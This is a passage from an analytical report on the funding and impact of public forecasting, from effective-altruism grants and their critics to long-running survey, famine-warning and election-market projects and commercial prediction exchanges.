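The foundation may have been disappointed with the results. People had raised doubts from the start. In the online discussion of the 2024 announcement, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who was himself connected to two forecasting groups, described the publicly visible impact of Metaculus and INFER as underwhelming for the money. Tereick replied that forecasting took only about 1% of the foundation's spending and wrote of judging its success in five to ten years, but the separate programme lasted a little over two years.

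### Other money that came and went

The FTX Future Fund was an even shorter-lived source. It launched in early 2022 with money from the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and others at the company, and collapsed with FTX that November. According to a passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on a wiki page titled *Open Philanthropy*, several projects that had received small grants from the blog soon got much bigger ones from the Future Fund. Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, did a lot of work for the FTX Foundation and says it went to waste when the money disappeared.

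Sempere had also worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019. It maintained Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain quantities, and created Squiggle, a programming language for the same purpose. A user can enter a range, such as 10 to 50, for each input and see the range of plausible results. QURI also built Metaforecast, a search tool for predictions from many different sites.

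In 2026 QURI went into maintenance mode, with no full-time staff and no plans for new research or software. Gooen was leaving for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which he thought would do more good, partly because he expected powerful AI soon. He also felt constrained by the cost of computing. The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which had helped fund QURI, was therefore not the direct cause. But Gooen said that raising even well under $1 million had been hard because most effective altruism donors had turned to areas like AI safety and biological risks. He noted that both the Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund had closed fairly quickly.

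The Long-Term Future Fund, another of QURI's funders, is also closing. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes its successor, which will focus on AI safety and governance and treat forecasting as a supporting field. Coefficient Giving has chosen a similar arrangement.

QURI has enough money committed to keep its main tools online for at least four years. Unlike a forecasting tournament, Guesstimate and Squiggle need only servers and occasional updates, so part-time help can keep them running. Metaforecast had already stopped working, and QURI is formally winding it down.

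### The case against more funding

The most widely discussed attack on forecasting grants came from Marcus, a trader who had ranked first on Manifold for about a year and made a five-figure sum on Polymarket. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he argues that donors have spent a great deal on forecasting but that it has changed few decisions. He thinks forecasters started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems to solve with it. He believes their enthusiasm survives because forecasting has become a custom among effective altruists and rationalists, who form overlapping communities interested in better reasoning. He says he is arguing against his own interest, since he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

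Marcus puts effective altruists' spending at nearly $100 million, but public records account for only about half of that. Coefficient Giving's $44 million is the largest part, and its AI-budget grants to FRI and published contracts with forecasting companies bring the total to about $47 million. Other donors and investors may have spent enough to make up the difference, but he doesn't list the amounts. He also made at least one mistake, writing that the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, had received millions for research and teaching. After its executive director replied that it had not and that most of its income came from clients, he promised a correction.

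Marcus's argument holds whatever the exact total, since even $47 million should have produced some visible benefit. How donors divided the money matters more. FRI, Metaculus and the University of Maryland received roughly four-fifths of the foundation's $44 million. Marcus thinks that if forecasts were useful, donors would mostly be paying teams of forecasters or subsidising markets on important questions. Instead, they paid for platforms, tools and research. This is a good argument against how donors spent the money, but not necessarily against paying for forecasts.

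Adam Siegel, who founded Cultivate Labs, defended the spending, arguing that $8 million goes quickly when an organisation is trying to get a US agency to use forecasts in its daily work. He said the organisation has to hire former senior officials just to get meetings with people who control budgets, then spend months on contracts that may prove impossible. This helps explain the cost, but it doesn't show that the grant achieved its purpose. Siegel knows this work well, though he has an interest in defending the grant because it supported the INFER site, which his company ran.

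### Did the forecasts change any decisions?

Marcus compares forecasting with charities whose results are easier to see. Campaigners can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and malaria charities can point to lives saved. He knows of no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision.

Rosenberg, who runs FRI, gave the fullest reply in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*, where he discloses his interest at the start. He says FRI has informed AI companies' safety policies, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at American and British agencies, but that most of the details are confidential.

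Secrecy could plausibly explain the thin public record. An AI company that asks how much a new model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reasons to keep the answer private. But outsiders can't tell whether FRI's forecasts changed a policy or merely appeared in a briefing. FRI has shown its case studies to its funders, and Open Philanthropy gave it another $10 million after two years of work, which counts in its favour. Open Philanthropy closed its forecasting fund a year later, but it may still have thought well of FRI.

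Rosenberg's best public example comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of catastrophes and tried to change each other's minds. The participants predicted that AI systems would soon get near-perfect scores on most existing tests. They also found that progress on those tests would do little to settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Open Philanthropy then invited proposals for better tests, and Rosenberg says its staff told FRI that the tournament had contributed to that decision.

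The foundation put money behind this decision, and its announcement cites the tournament. But the foundation was FRI's main funder and already believed in forecasting. FRI also benefited, as Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records $100,000 to FRI through a call for new AI tests, apparently the same one. So forecasts can influence a sympathetic foundation, but a sceptical ministry would be much harder to influence.

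Rosenberg also lists citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, RAND's work and major newspapers. He thinks the fair comparison is with think tanks and with research groups such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics for anyone to use. The benefits of such work are spread across many readers and hard to trace to one decision. If donors rejected everything without a traceable result, they would also have to stop funding most policy research.

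The comparison suits FRI, which mostly does research, better than it suits a site built to serve particular officials. It also doesn't show that forecasting is the best use of the next dollar. Marcus answered that many kinds of work have diffuse benefits, and asked FRI to estimate the value of a changed decision and how much FRI had raised the probability of that change. Rosenberg himself has been disappointed by most attempts to measure the impact of think tanks.

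Another critic said Rosenberg's reply relied mostly on arguments about AI, so donors should compare FRI with other AI safety projects. Rosenberg broadly agreed, because most of FRI's funding supports work on AI. Coefficient Giving will make roughly that comparison under its new arrangement.

A forecast may also change a decision for the worse. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 1% or less. One commenter considered that absurdly low and worried that FRI's advice might have weakened AI companies' safety policies. Rosenberg replied that this advice has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists have tended to agree. He conceded that both groups have often underestimated progress in AI, and that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream" he has long had for it.

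The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform that collects predictions of research results, described a use for forecasts that doesn't depend on a powerful official. Researchers have to guess the size of an effect before an experiment to decide how many participants they need. If the effect is half as large as they guessed, they need about four times as many people to detect it. Vivalt now always uses forecasts when choosing the size of an experiment, so they directly affect the decision. Better forecasts could prevent studies that are too small to detect the effect.

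Vivalt also answered Marcus's suggestion that asking three smart people works better than consulting a crowd. In her research, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remainder by about another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original error. Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first five or ten people, so Marcus may be right that such a question doesn't need a crowd of thousands. But asking three people and averaging their answers is still a small prediction poll.

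### Is forecasting a tool looking for a problem?

Marcus compares forecasting to blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, because enthusiasts of both became attached to the tool first and then looked for uses. He objects to the question "How can we leverage forecasting into better decisions?" because he thinks people should start with the decision and then choose a tool.

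The Swift Centre's executive director, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, wrote *Why forecasting fails decision makers* for an essay competition on that question. He agrees with much of Marcus's diagnosis. He found that senior officials often did not know which risks to think about, so they were given precise probabilities for questions they hadn't asked. A raw percentage might never reach a minister, because the staff who clear papers would send it back as too technical. He also writes that the British government has closed its internal forecasting market, presumably Cosmic Bazaar.

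He thinks donors should have paid for help with using forecasts. He says the Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were both interested in his workshops, but he could not raise enough money to cover the six months needed to get through their purchasing rules. Meanwhile, donors put tens of millions into platforms and research. He sells the kind of service he wants donors to fund, and he admits to some resentment. But his account is specific and consistent with what American officials told Samotin and colleagues about their own agencies' neglect of forecasts.

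Siegel says that Inkling Markets, which he founded in 2006, and then Cultivate Labs have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks. He says the clients that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders did not use the results, and that none cancelled because of poor software or inaccurate forecasts. Some managers ignored accurate forecasts that products would launch late or budgets would be overspent, because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

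Siegel has an obvious reason to blame his customers instead of his product. Customers may also give a vendor a polite excuse for leaving, and his count excludes organisations that doubted the forecasts and never signed up. But a vendor would normally prefer to say that his customers acted on the forecasts and profited, so his admission that so many ignored them is more credible than his claim that accuracy was never the problem.

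If he is right, more accurate forecasts will do little for most organisations until their leaders have a reason to act on them. Marcus would take this as grounds to stop funding. Siegel wants donors to pay for research on the few organisations that do use forecasts, and for ways to get leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. He has also started putting forecasts inside broader accounts of what might happen, because executives rarely think in single percentages. This may make forecasts easier to use, but he admits it does not remove a manager's incentive to ignore bad news.

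A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, values the process of forecasting more than the forecasts themselves. His organisation paid to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Most people he interviewed beforehand saw good forecasts almost as a side effect of asking clear questions and finding out where colleagues disagreed. The Swift Centre's director similarly thinks forecasting becomes useful when two people in a meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart.

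The claim that forecasting improves discussions is probably the best answer to the charge that it solves no real problem, since confused meetings are common. But it weakens the case for public forecasts. A better discussion mainly benefits the participants, so their organisation has a reason to pay for it. Someone who reads the final probability on a website gets little of that benefit.

### Is it mainly a custom?

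Marcus thinks forecasting grants continue partly because effective altruists enjoy forecasting, which lets them prove others wrong and feel they are improving the world. Some forecasters recognise this in themselves. Lifland wrote in 2024 that he had been "somewhat addicted" to Metaculus and then Manifold, and spent more time on them than he would endorse on reflection.

But people can enjoy something useful, so a better test is whether the community follows its own forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk. If the community's members trusted those estimates, some should have moved money away from preventing extinction. One critic thought it very unlikely that this had happened. Tereick says the tournament did change some people's beliefs, which changed some careers and spending, but he gives no examples. The Swift Centre's director has seen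 organisations in the movement read forecasts with interest and then ignore them when making decisions.

The evidence is stronger that forecasts of when AI will reach human-level ability have influenced people's careers and donations. Rosenberg cites *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Lifland and others that reached a large audience. But Lifland distinguishes such work from tournaments. He wrote under the LessWrong copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the main value of such work comes from deep thinking and new concepts rather than specific probabilities, and he agreed with the direction of Marcus's criticism of conventional forecasting. The influence of *AI 2027* is therefore a poor argument for funding another prediction site.

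The main funder, Coefficient Giving, also fits the custom explanation badly. Its grantmakers forecast the results of their own grants and later check those forecasts, so it had a practical use for forecasting. A foundation that supported forecasting only out of habit would also probably not have closed the fund.

### What evidence would settle it?

An independent reviewer could examine the confidential cases. The reviewer would need to see a draft policy from before the forecast, the final version, and any other advice the company or agency received. Vivalt similarly suggested that forecasting groups pool their private projects and estimate how much spending the forecasts had influenced. She expects most organisations that show interest in forecasts to do nothing substantial with them, so a fair review would have to include those cases.

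Managers could give cleaner evidence of whether forecasts change decisions by writing down, before seeing a forecast, what they plan to do and what probability would change their mind. A foundation might plan to fund a vaccine project but agree to drop it if forecasters put the chance of regulatory approval below 20%. Suppose managers bought one forecasting question for each of 100 decisions, at the $24,000 per question that GiveWell paid, and five forecasts crossed the agreed threshold. Each changed decision would have cost $480,000. That would be a small expense for a decision about a war, but far too much for most small grants.

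A randomised trial could show what happens when nobody makes such promises. Researchers would give forecasts to a random half of decision-makers and compare the two groups' choices. Vivalt is planning a trial of how forecasts affect decisions. Such a trial may need to be large. If officials would otherwise approve half of all proposals, and forecasts raise the approval rate by five percentage points, researchers would need about 1,600 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. They could also miss the effect if forecasts changed equal numbers of decisions in each direction. Recording each official's provisional choice beforehand would avoid that problem and reduce the number of decisions needed.

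## Which public forecasting has lasted, and on what money?

Many of the projects in this history ran for less than a decade, but a few public forecasts have lasted much longer. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, began in 1968. FEWS NET, a US-funded network that warns of famines, began in 1985, and the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for betting on elections, opened in 1988. PredictIt, a larger exchange on the Iowa model, has operated since 2014. All four were still running in 2026, though three had closed for a time or nearly closed.

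| | Who pays | Who hosts | Who uses the output | Known cost | What nearly ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | University of Iowa, with some grants | Its business school | Teachers and researchers | No public total | Nothing on record |
| PredictIt | Traders, through fees | A New Zealand university at first, with a US company running it | Political enthusiasts and researchers | No public total | A regulator's withdrawal of permission in 2022 |
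| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia | Its research department | Central bankers, economists, businesses | No public total | The original sponsors' loss of interest by 1990 |
| FEWS NET | US government | Contractors working for the government | Aid agencies and US officials | About $35 million a year | A freeze on foreign aid in 2025 |

### A $500 market in a business school

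The Iowa market started with a conversation in a bar soon after polls failed to predict Jesse Jackson's win in Michigan's 1988 Democratic caucus. Three University of Iowa professors thought a market could do better, according to the betting news site InGame. They opened one on that year's presidential election to members of the university. Its 155 active traders exchanged contracts worth $8,123.

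The first contracts paid one cent for each percentage point of the vote a candidate received, so a contract on a candidate who won 44% paid 44 cents. A price of 46 cents meant traders expected about 46%. In 1992 the professors added winner-take-all contracts, which pay only if a candidate wins the popular vote. Traders can buy a complete set of contracts from the exchange for $1, and the set always pays $1, so the university cannot lose money on the result. It also does not pay for a market maker.

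US law normally requires anyone who runs a futures exchange to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In 1992 and 1993 the commission's staff told the university in no-action letters that they would not recommend enforcement if the market kept to certain conditions. Victoria University of Wellington (2014), which later asked for a similar letter, listed the main ones: nobody could invest more than $500 in a market, no more than 2,000 people could trade on an election, and the operators could not advertise. The CFTC's *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* notes that the 1993 letter was issued "without asserting jurisdiction", meaning that the staff had not decided whether they had the power to stop the market.

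These conditions made the market unattractive as a business. Even if 2,000 people had each invested the maximum, only $1 million would have been at stake in an election. A university could still justify the market as a teaching tool. In 1997 the US Department of Education gave $443,000 towards a three-year project to bring it to 45 colleges, many of them serving mainly minority students. The University of Iowa's *UI program teaches 'economic literacy' to students nationwide* puts the total budget at $1.3 million, of which the university contributed $448,900 and the colleges $408,788, much of it in kind, such as staff time. The project was meant to reach 5,400 students, at about $240 each. Its sponsors wanted students to learn how markets work, so they did not need to put a value on the election forecasts.

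The university also paid costs that would have been hard for an independent site to cover. Two of the professors developed the original trading software, and the Iowa Electronic Markets' *About the IEMXchange* says that university programmers completely rewrote it in 2015–16. In 2026 the public could trade on which party would control each house of Congress, and teachers could arrange separate markets for their classes.

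### Did the Iowa market beat the polls?

The market's reputation rests largely on *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008). The paper compared each of 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the market's price on the last day of polling. The market was closer to the final vote 74% of the time, and in every election it beat the polls when the vote was more than 100 days away. In the last five days of the campaigns, its average error was 1.20 percentage points, compared with 1.62 for the polls.

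The traders were far from a representative sample of voters. In 2000, three-quarters of them were men and a fifth lived in Iowa. This doesn't necessarily matter, because traders try to predict how other people will vote rather than report how they would vote themselves, as poll respondents do.

The same difference makes the comparison unfair, according to Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*. A poll measures opinion on the day, and early leads usually shrink before the election. Anyone who knows this can turn a poll into a forecast. They did so with the equation

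expected vote − 50 = α + β × (poll − 50)

where both the poll and the vote are the percentage for the president's party, leaving out third parties. They estimated α and β separately for each of the last 200 days of a campaign, using polls and results from earlier elections only. At 200 days, β was below 0.4. If the president's party had 60% in the polls, the equation would therefore predict less than 54%, plus a small adjustment from α because early polls tend to understate that party's vote.

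Erikson and Wlezien agreed that the market beat the raw polls, with an average error of 2.41 points against 4.46. But the equation's forecasts were more accurate than the market in three of the five elections. When they averaged a week's polls first, its forecasts were more accurate in four and tied in the other. They also converted the polls into each candidate's chance of winning, and these estimates beat the market's winner-take-all prices in all four elections that had them. Traders had been too unsure that candidates with comfortable leads would win.

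Berg and colleagues used raw polls because newspapers print them, experts disagree about how to adjust them, and many other subjects have no long record of polls from which to estimate an adjustment. This is a fair defence of markets as a general tool. But presidential elections have a long record, so anyone who only wanted a good election forecast could have got one from old polls and a simple equation. Neither study can settle the matter, because polls within a campaign tend to err in the same direction, so 964 polls from five elections provide much less evidence than 964 independent polls would. The market's average error ranged from 0.84 points in 2000 to 5.68 in 1992.

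The $500 limit may have contributed to the errors. Erikson and Wlezien write that an investor with a modest knowledge of polling history would have made "handsome profits", but a trader who can stake only $500 has little to gain by correcting a price.

In November 2026, *Forecasting 2026 Congressional Control* (Gruca and Rietz, 2026) compared the Iowa market with Kalshi, a much larger commercial exchange. Prices on both exchanges favoured the Democrats to win the House of Representatives, but prices in the markets on the Senate alone differed. In markets on both houses together, the favourite outcome on each exchange moved from a divided Congress to Democratic control of both. One day's price change on either exchange did not reliably help to predict the next day's change on the other.

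Gruca and Rietz also looked for momentum, a tendency for a rise one day to be followed by another the next. They found it on Kalshi but found no statistically significant sign of it in the Iowa market. An efficient market should have none, because traders who expected the second rise would have bought on the first day. Gruca and Rietz suggest that Kalshi has momentum because its size attracts large speculators, people insuring against losses, and traders who follow trends.

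If a market capped at $500 a person really keeps up with one many times its size, a public election forecast can be very cheap. But daily prices cannot show whether Iowa's traders were copying Kalshi's prices within hours, in which case their market would add little information of its own. The test also examined how prices moved, not how accurate they were. Both researchers help run the Iowa market. Gruca is its director, according to the University of Iowa's *Trying to figure out how political prediction markets work*, and the Tippie College of Business (2026) lists Rietz as a board member.

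### PredictIt and the limits of a no-action letter

Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, asked the CFTC in August 2014 for permission to run a similar market for Americans. It proposed a cap of $850 per person instead of Iowa's $500, because $500 in 1992 was equivalent to $845 after inflation. It also asked for 5,000 traders instead of 2,000, arguing that people who signed up and never traded were taking places from people who would. Three professors and an administrator would oversee the market without pay, and fees would cover only its costs. Aristotle, an American company, would check traders' identities and handle payments.

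The CFTC's staff agreed that autumn, and PredictIt became the main legal place for Americans to bet on politics. Its traders funded it through fees, which PredictIt's *Your profit and our fee* lists as 10% of profits and another 5% of withdrawals by US customers. The fees meant the university didn't have to find a sponsor, but they also made the prices less accurate. Someone who deposits $90 and buys 100 shares at 90 cents each receives $100 if the event happens. She then pays $1 on her $10 profit and $4.95 to withdraw the rest, which leaves $94.05. She breaks even on average only if the true chance is almost 96%. A trader who keeps her money in the account for many bets loses less to the withdrawal fee.

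In August 2022 the CFTC's staff withdrew the letter, saying that the market had not kept to its terms. PredictIt's supporters sued, and a federal court let the market stay open while the case continued. InGame reports that a judge ruled in PredictIt's favour in July 2025 and that the two sides then settled. The University of Iowa has relied on the same kind of letter for more than 30 years, so the legal form alone doesn't explain PredictIt's trouble. A market run by a few professors might not have survived three years of litigation, but PredictIt had a company behind it with a commercial reason to keep going.

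On 14 July 2025 the CFTC issued new terms that allow the university to hand the market to the Prediction Market Research Consortium, a US nonprofit whose board of academics would choose the contracts. The consortium can remove board members only for cause, and it may spend trading fees on their pay, on running the market and on research. It may also hire Aristotle to run daily operations. The CFTC dropped the 5,000-trader limit because it had shut newcomers out of popular contracts and left prices stuck. The new investment cap matches the legal limit on donations to a candidate, currently $3,500, which is about three times what the 2014 cap would be after adjusting for inflation. The terms still forbid contracts on war, terrorism and assassination.

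Aristotle had also applied for its own exchange licence in 2021 and received it in September 2025. Six months later, it sold the licensed business to Underdog, a fantasy sports company that wanted to offer sports contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Fantasy Sports Firm Underdog Acquires Derivatives Exchange* (2026) reports that Aristotle would keep control of PredictIt, so the academics on the nonprofit's board may have less influence than the CFTC's letter implies.

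### Why a central bank rescued a survey

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, one of the 12 regional banks in the US central banking system, runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Each quarter, its staff ask economists to forecast growth, inflation, unemployment and other figures. They also ask for some probabilities, such as the chance that the economy will shrink in each of the next four quarters, and average the answers. The survey has no traders and pays no prizes. Averaging probabilities makes it partly a prediction poll, about 40 years older than the ones IARPA paid for.

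The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, started the survey in 1968. More than 50 forecasters took part each quarter in the early years, but *Introducing* (Croushore 1993) reports that fewer than 20 did by 1988. The sponsors were also losing interest, and Victor Zarnowitz, the economist who had promoted the survey and studied its results, had retired from his university post. The sponsors stopped the survey after the first quarter of 1990.

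Dean Croushore, then an economist at the Philadelphia bank, had just used the survey in his research. He contacted Zarnowitz and the bureau, and both were happy for the bank to take over. The survey might well have ended if he had been working on something else that year. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes how he and a colleague, Leonard Mills, filled the one missing quarter by asking forecasters for printed copies of the predictions they had made at the time. They also set tighter deadlines and recruited new participants, which brought the number back into the 30s.

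The bank had its own use for the forecasts. A change in interest rates takes six months or more to affect the economy and even longer to affect inflation, so central bankers have to act on what they think will happen. They also need to know what inflation other people expect, because it affects borrowing. If a bank lends at 5% and borrowers expect prices to rise by 3%, the loan really costs them about 2%. If they expect 4%, it costs them only about 1%, and they have more reason to borrow. According to Croushore, one reason for the takeover was to continue the record of inflation expectations.

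This makes the survey useful even when its forecasts are wrong. Several early studies found that the forecasts were biased or ignored available information. A tournament organiser would consider that a failure, but a central bank benefits from knowing that economists expect too much inflation. In 2012, soon after the Federal Reserve announced a 2% inflation target, the staff asked forecasters whether they believed in it. Almost three-quarters gave long-run forecasts close to 2%, while eight expected inflation to stay higher.

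The survey is probably cheap to run, though the bank does not seem to publish its cost. The participants already make forecasts for their employers, mostly banks, investment firms and other companies, so the staff only have to collect and combine the numbers. Congress does not vote on the Federal Reserve's budget each year, which protects the survey from the kind of fight that ended the Policy Analysis Market. Anyone can download the results and each participant's answers, with code numbers in place of names. The bank loses nothing by sharing them and benefits from outside economists' research on the data. The bank also took over the Livingston Survey, an older poll of economists that a Philadelphia newspaper used to run.

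### A famine warning system goes dark

FEWS NET shows that a forecast can have committed users and still lose its funding. The US government created it after the African famines of the mid-1980s. Expert analysts combine satellite images, crop reports, food prices and local knowledge to project about eight months ahead how many people will need food aid and where. They don't use crowd forecasts or betting.

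It also costs far more than the other three. HigherGov's *Famine Early Warning Systems Network 7 (FEWS NET 7)* shows that the government committed $209.4 million under a contract that began in April 2019, or about $35 million a year up to spring 2025. At that rate, the network spends as much in 15 months as the combined value of the grants in Coefficient Giving's largest published list of forecasting grants. Chemonics, a development contractor, received $149.8 million of the total, and the American Institutes for Research received most of the rest.

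The network may still be worth its cost. FEWS NET (2025) says its analysis helps the government decide how much food to buy from American farmers and where to send it, and in 2023 the United States bought $2.1 billion worth. The network would cover its annual cost if it kept 1.7% of that food from going to the wrong place. Its use is also better documented than that of most crowd forecasts. A former adviser to USAID, the US foreign aid agency, told NPR that in 2024 the data helped officials choose which towns in Sudan's Nuba Mountains should receive airdrops of food (*Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026). This is one user's account, but it describes a specific decision and how the forecast contributed to it.

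None of this protected the network in January 2025, when President Trump froze foreign aid and ordered contractors to stop work. Chemonics had begun a new five-year order worth $65.5 million only three months earlier. The website went offline, and the network published only one report before it returned in June. USAID had funded the network and was one of its main users, so dismantling the agency removed both the money and much of the demand. Charities, UN agencies and other governments still wanted the forecasts, but they were used to getting them for free, and no other sponsor restored the service during those months.

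Most of the service came back. The network relaunched its website in June 2025 with a global update, restarted reports on selected countries in July and promised to restore the rest over the following months. Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* reported that the network's management was moving to the State Department. By January 2026, the network was publishing weekly weather warnings, monthly food prices and regular outlooks again. Its June 2026 outlook projected that 115–125 million people would need food aid that December, and it covered Yemen, Afghanistan and Somalia. But analysts could not later collect all the local data they had missed during the shutdown.

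In August 2026 the network left those three countries out of its regular outlook, and aid workers noticed that its reports on Somalia had stopped. About 6.5 million Somalis were short of food. The United States had cut its aid to all three countries, and Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, accused the government of hiding the damage. The State Department said coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. Both explanations fit the timing, since a government has less use for forecasts about a country once it stops sending food there. After NPR asked about the omission, the department said on 31 August that reporting on all three would resume in September. The network had also published nothing on Gaza since the previous autumn.

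Aid workers had valued FEWS NET partly because it was independent of the countries it covered, whose governments often dislike admitting to a famine. But it always depended on the government that paid for it, which mattered less while that government wanted to be the first to know about famines.

### What the survivors have in common

In three of the four cases, the host or funder used the output for its own work. Iowa's professors teach with their market, the Philadelphia bank studies expectations, and USAID needed to know where to send food. The exception is PredictIt, whose traders pay for the chance to bet. All four cover the same few subjects repeatedly, so their staff can reuse old questions and methods, and their records become more valuable each year. Nobody could now recreate a quarterly series of economists' expectations going back to 1968. All except FEWS NET get their forecasts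 almost free, from traders who bring their own money or economists whose employers already pay them.

These traits do not guarantee that a project will last, since others with the same traits have failed. SciCast failed despite having a university host. Cosmic Bazaar has reportedly closed, although it belonged to a British government office that had a use for its forecasts. The economists' survey had a narrow subject, unpaid forecasters and a record of more than 20 years when its first sponsors gave it up.

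A few projects could also have survived by luck. Suppose 30 forecasting projects had started in 1988, each with a 5% chance of closing in any year, whatever its design. After 38 years, about 14% (0.95³⁸) would remain, or roughly four projects. Someone who studied only those four would probably find several things they had in common, but none of those things would be the reason the projects survived. A fair test would need a list of every project that started, including small university markets that closed without anyone writing about them.

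The change of host in 1990 gives a somewhat better clue, because the economists' survey kept its subject and much of its method. The survey had shrunk to fewer than 20 forecasters under sponsors who had little use for the results, but it has continued for 36 years under a central bank that needed them. The comparison is still imperfect, because Croushore and Mills also recruited a new panel and ran the survey more efficiently. The bureau might have kept it alive too if it had employed someone as determined.

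## Do commercial prediction markets now supply the public good?

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, let anyone read their prices for free. Traders and investors cover the costs, so no foundation or government agency has to. This has largely solved the funding problem for a few popular subjects, such as national elections, interest rates and wars in the news. It has done much less for the long-range and specialised questions that sponsors have paid forecasters to answer, because few people want to bet on them.

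Intrade, an earlier exchange run from Dublin, had plenty of customers and took bets from Americans on elections and other events without an American licence. In November 2012 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, sued it for illegally offering contracts to US customers, and Intrade told those customers to close their accounts. It stopped all trading the following March, citing financial irregularities.

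Kalshi obtained a federal licence before it opened in 2021. Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, opened without one. In January 2022 it paid the CFTC a $1.4 million penalty and blocked American users. It now has a small licensed exchange for Americans. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* reports that this exchange handled $1.3 billion of trading in April 2026, against $9 billion on the international site. The CFTC does not regulate the international site, and Americans can reach it by disguising their location.

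### Who pays for the free prices?

Kalshi charges a fee on trades. Under its standard schedule in 2025, a trader who accepted someone else's offer paid

fee = 0.07 × number of contracts × p × (1 − p)

where p is the price in dollars. The fee on one contract was 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents, and 0.63 cents at 90 cents. Polymarket's international site charged no trading fees for years and lived on investors' money. In October 2025 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket and to distribute its data to financial firms.

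Neither company loses much by showing its prices to people who never trade. Traders have to see the prices anyway, and news stories that quote them are free advertising.

Somebody still has to lose money to the well-informed traders. In a survey reported in Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026), a large majority of users said they had lost money. New York City Council investigators found that individuals had lost far more heavily than institutions, and young people more heavily than older people, according to a press release quoted in Gouker's *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (2026). Public money would have covered such losses in the Policy Analysis Market, but on the commercial exchanges they fall on ordinary customers, many of whom probably did not intend to pay for a public service.

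### What people trade

Trading has grown very quickly. Pew puts the two exchanges' combined volume for April 2026 at about $24 billion, up from under $5 billion seven months earlier. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) puts the July total at $53 billion and attributes most of the recent growth to sports. *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (Basis Desk, 2026) reports an industry-wide total for October, calculated by the investment firm a16z crypto, that exceeds the totals for 2024 and 2025 combined.

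These figures exaggerate how much money people spend. Pew counts each contract at the $1 it would pay if it won, so someone who buys 10,000 contracts at one cent each spends $100 and adds $10,000 to the volume. Other counts differ widely. DefiLlama's *Are Prediction Markets Still Hot?* reports a July total of $19 billion, with Kalshi well ahead of Polymarket, while Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) reports $98 billion for Polymarket and $15 billion for Kalshi in October.

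The mix of subjects is clearer than the totals. Pew's shares cover July 2024 to early May 2026 and leave out Polymarket's small American exchange:

| Subject | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 80% | 39% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

Elections happen only periodically. In October and November 2024, before Kalshi offered sports, politics made up 90% of its trading. On one Sunday in September 2026, American football alone accounted for 59% of prediction market volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026).

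*How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde 2026) reports that people traded $2.7 billion on the 2026 US midterms, about 2% of what a16z counted for the industry in October alone. Traders had already put $3.1 billion into the 2028 elections, almost all of it on the presidency. In 2026, they traded $638 million on races for governor and only $174 million on other state and local contests, including referendums. A voter looking for a forecast on a county ballot measure would probably have found none.

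Very little trading concerns policy. The most careful attempt to measure it is Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). It was written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs a company selling AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets. He started with about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed subjects such as sport and celebrities, and used AI tools to sort the rest. He judged 6,797 of them potentially useful to someone other than a bettor. Trading in those markets was about $466 million a month by the end of that period, or roughly 2% of Pew's total for April if the two measures are comparable.

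### The case that subsidies are no longer needed

Even 2% of this industry is a lot of trading by the standards of public forecasting. *Asterisk* classes 2,821 markets as monitoring risks, such as a bank failure or a Pakistani strike on India. Trading in them had reached $3.8 billion, with a median of $82,000 per market. SciCast had less than a third as many questions. Nearly 200 of the risk markets covered armed conflicts and resolved daily or weekly, so a shipping company could follow an escalation almost as it happened.

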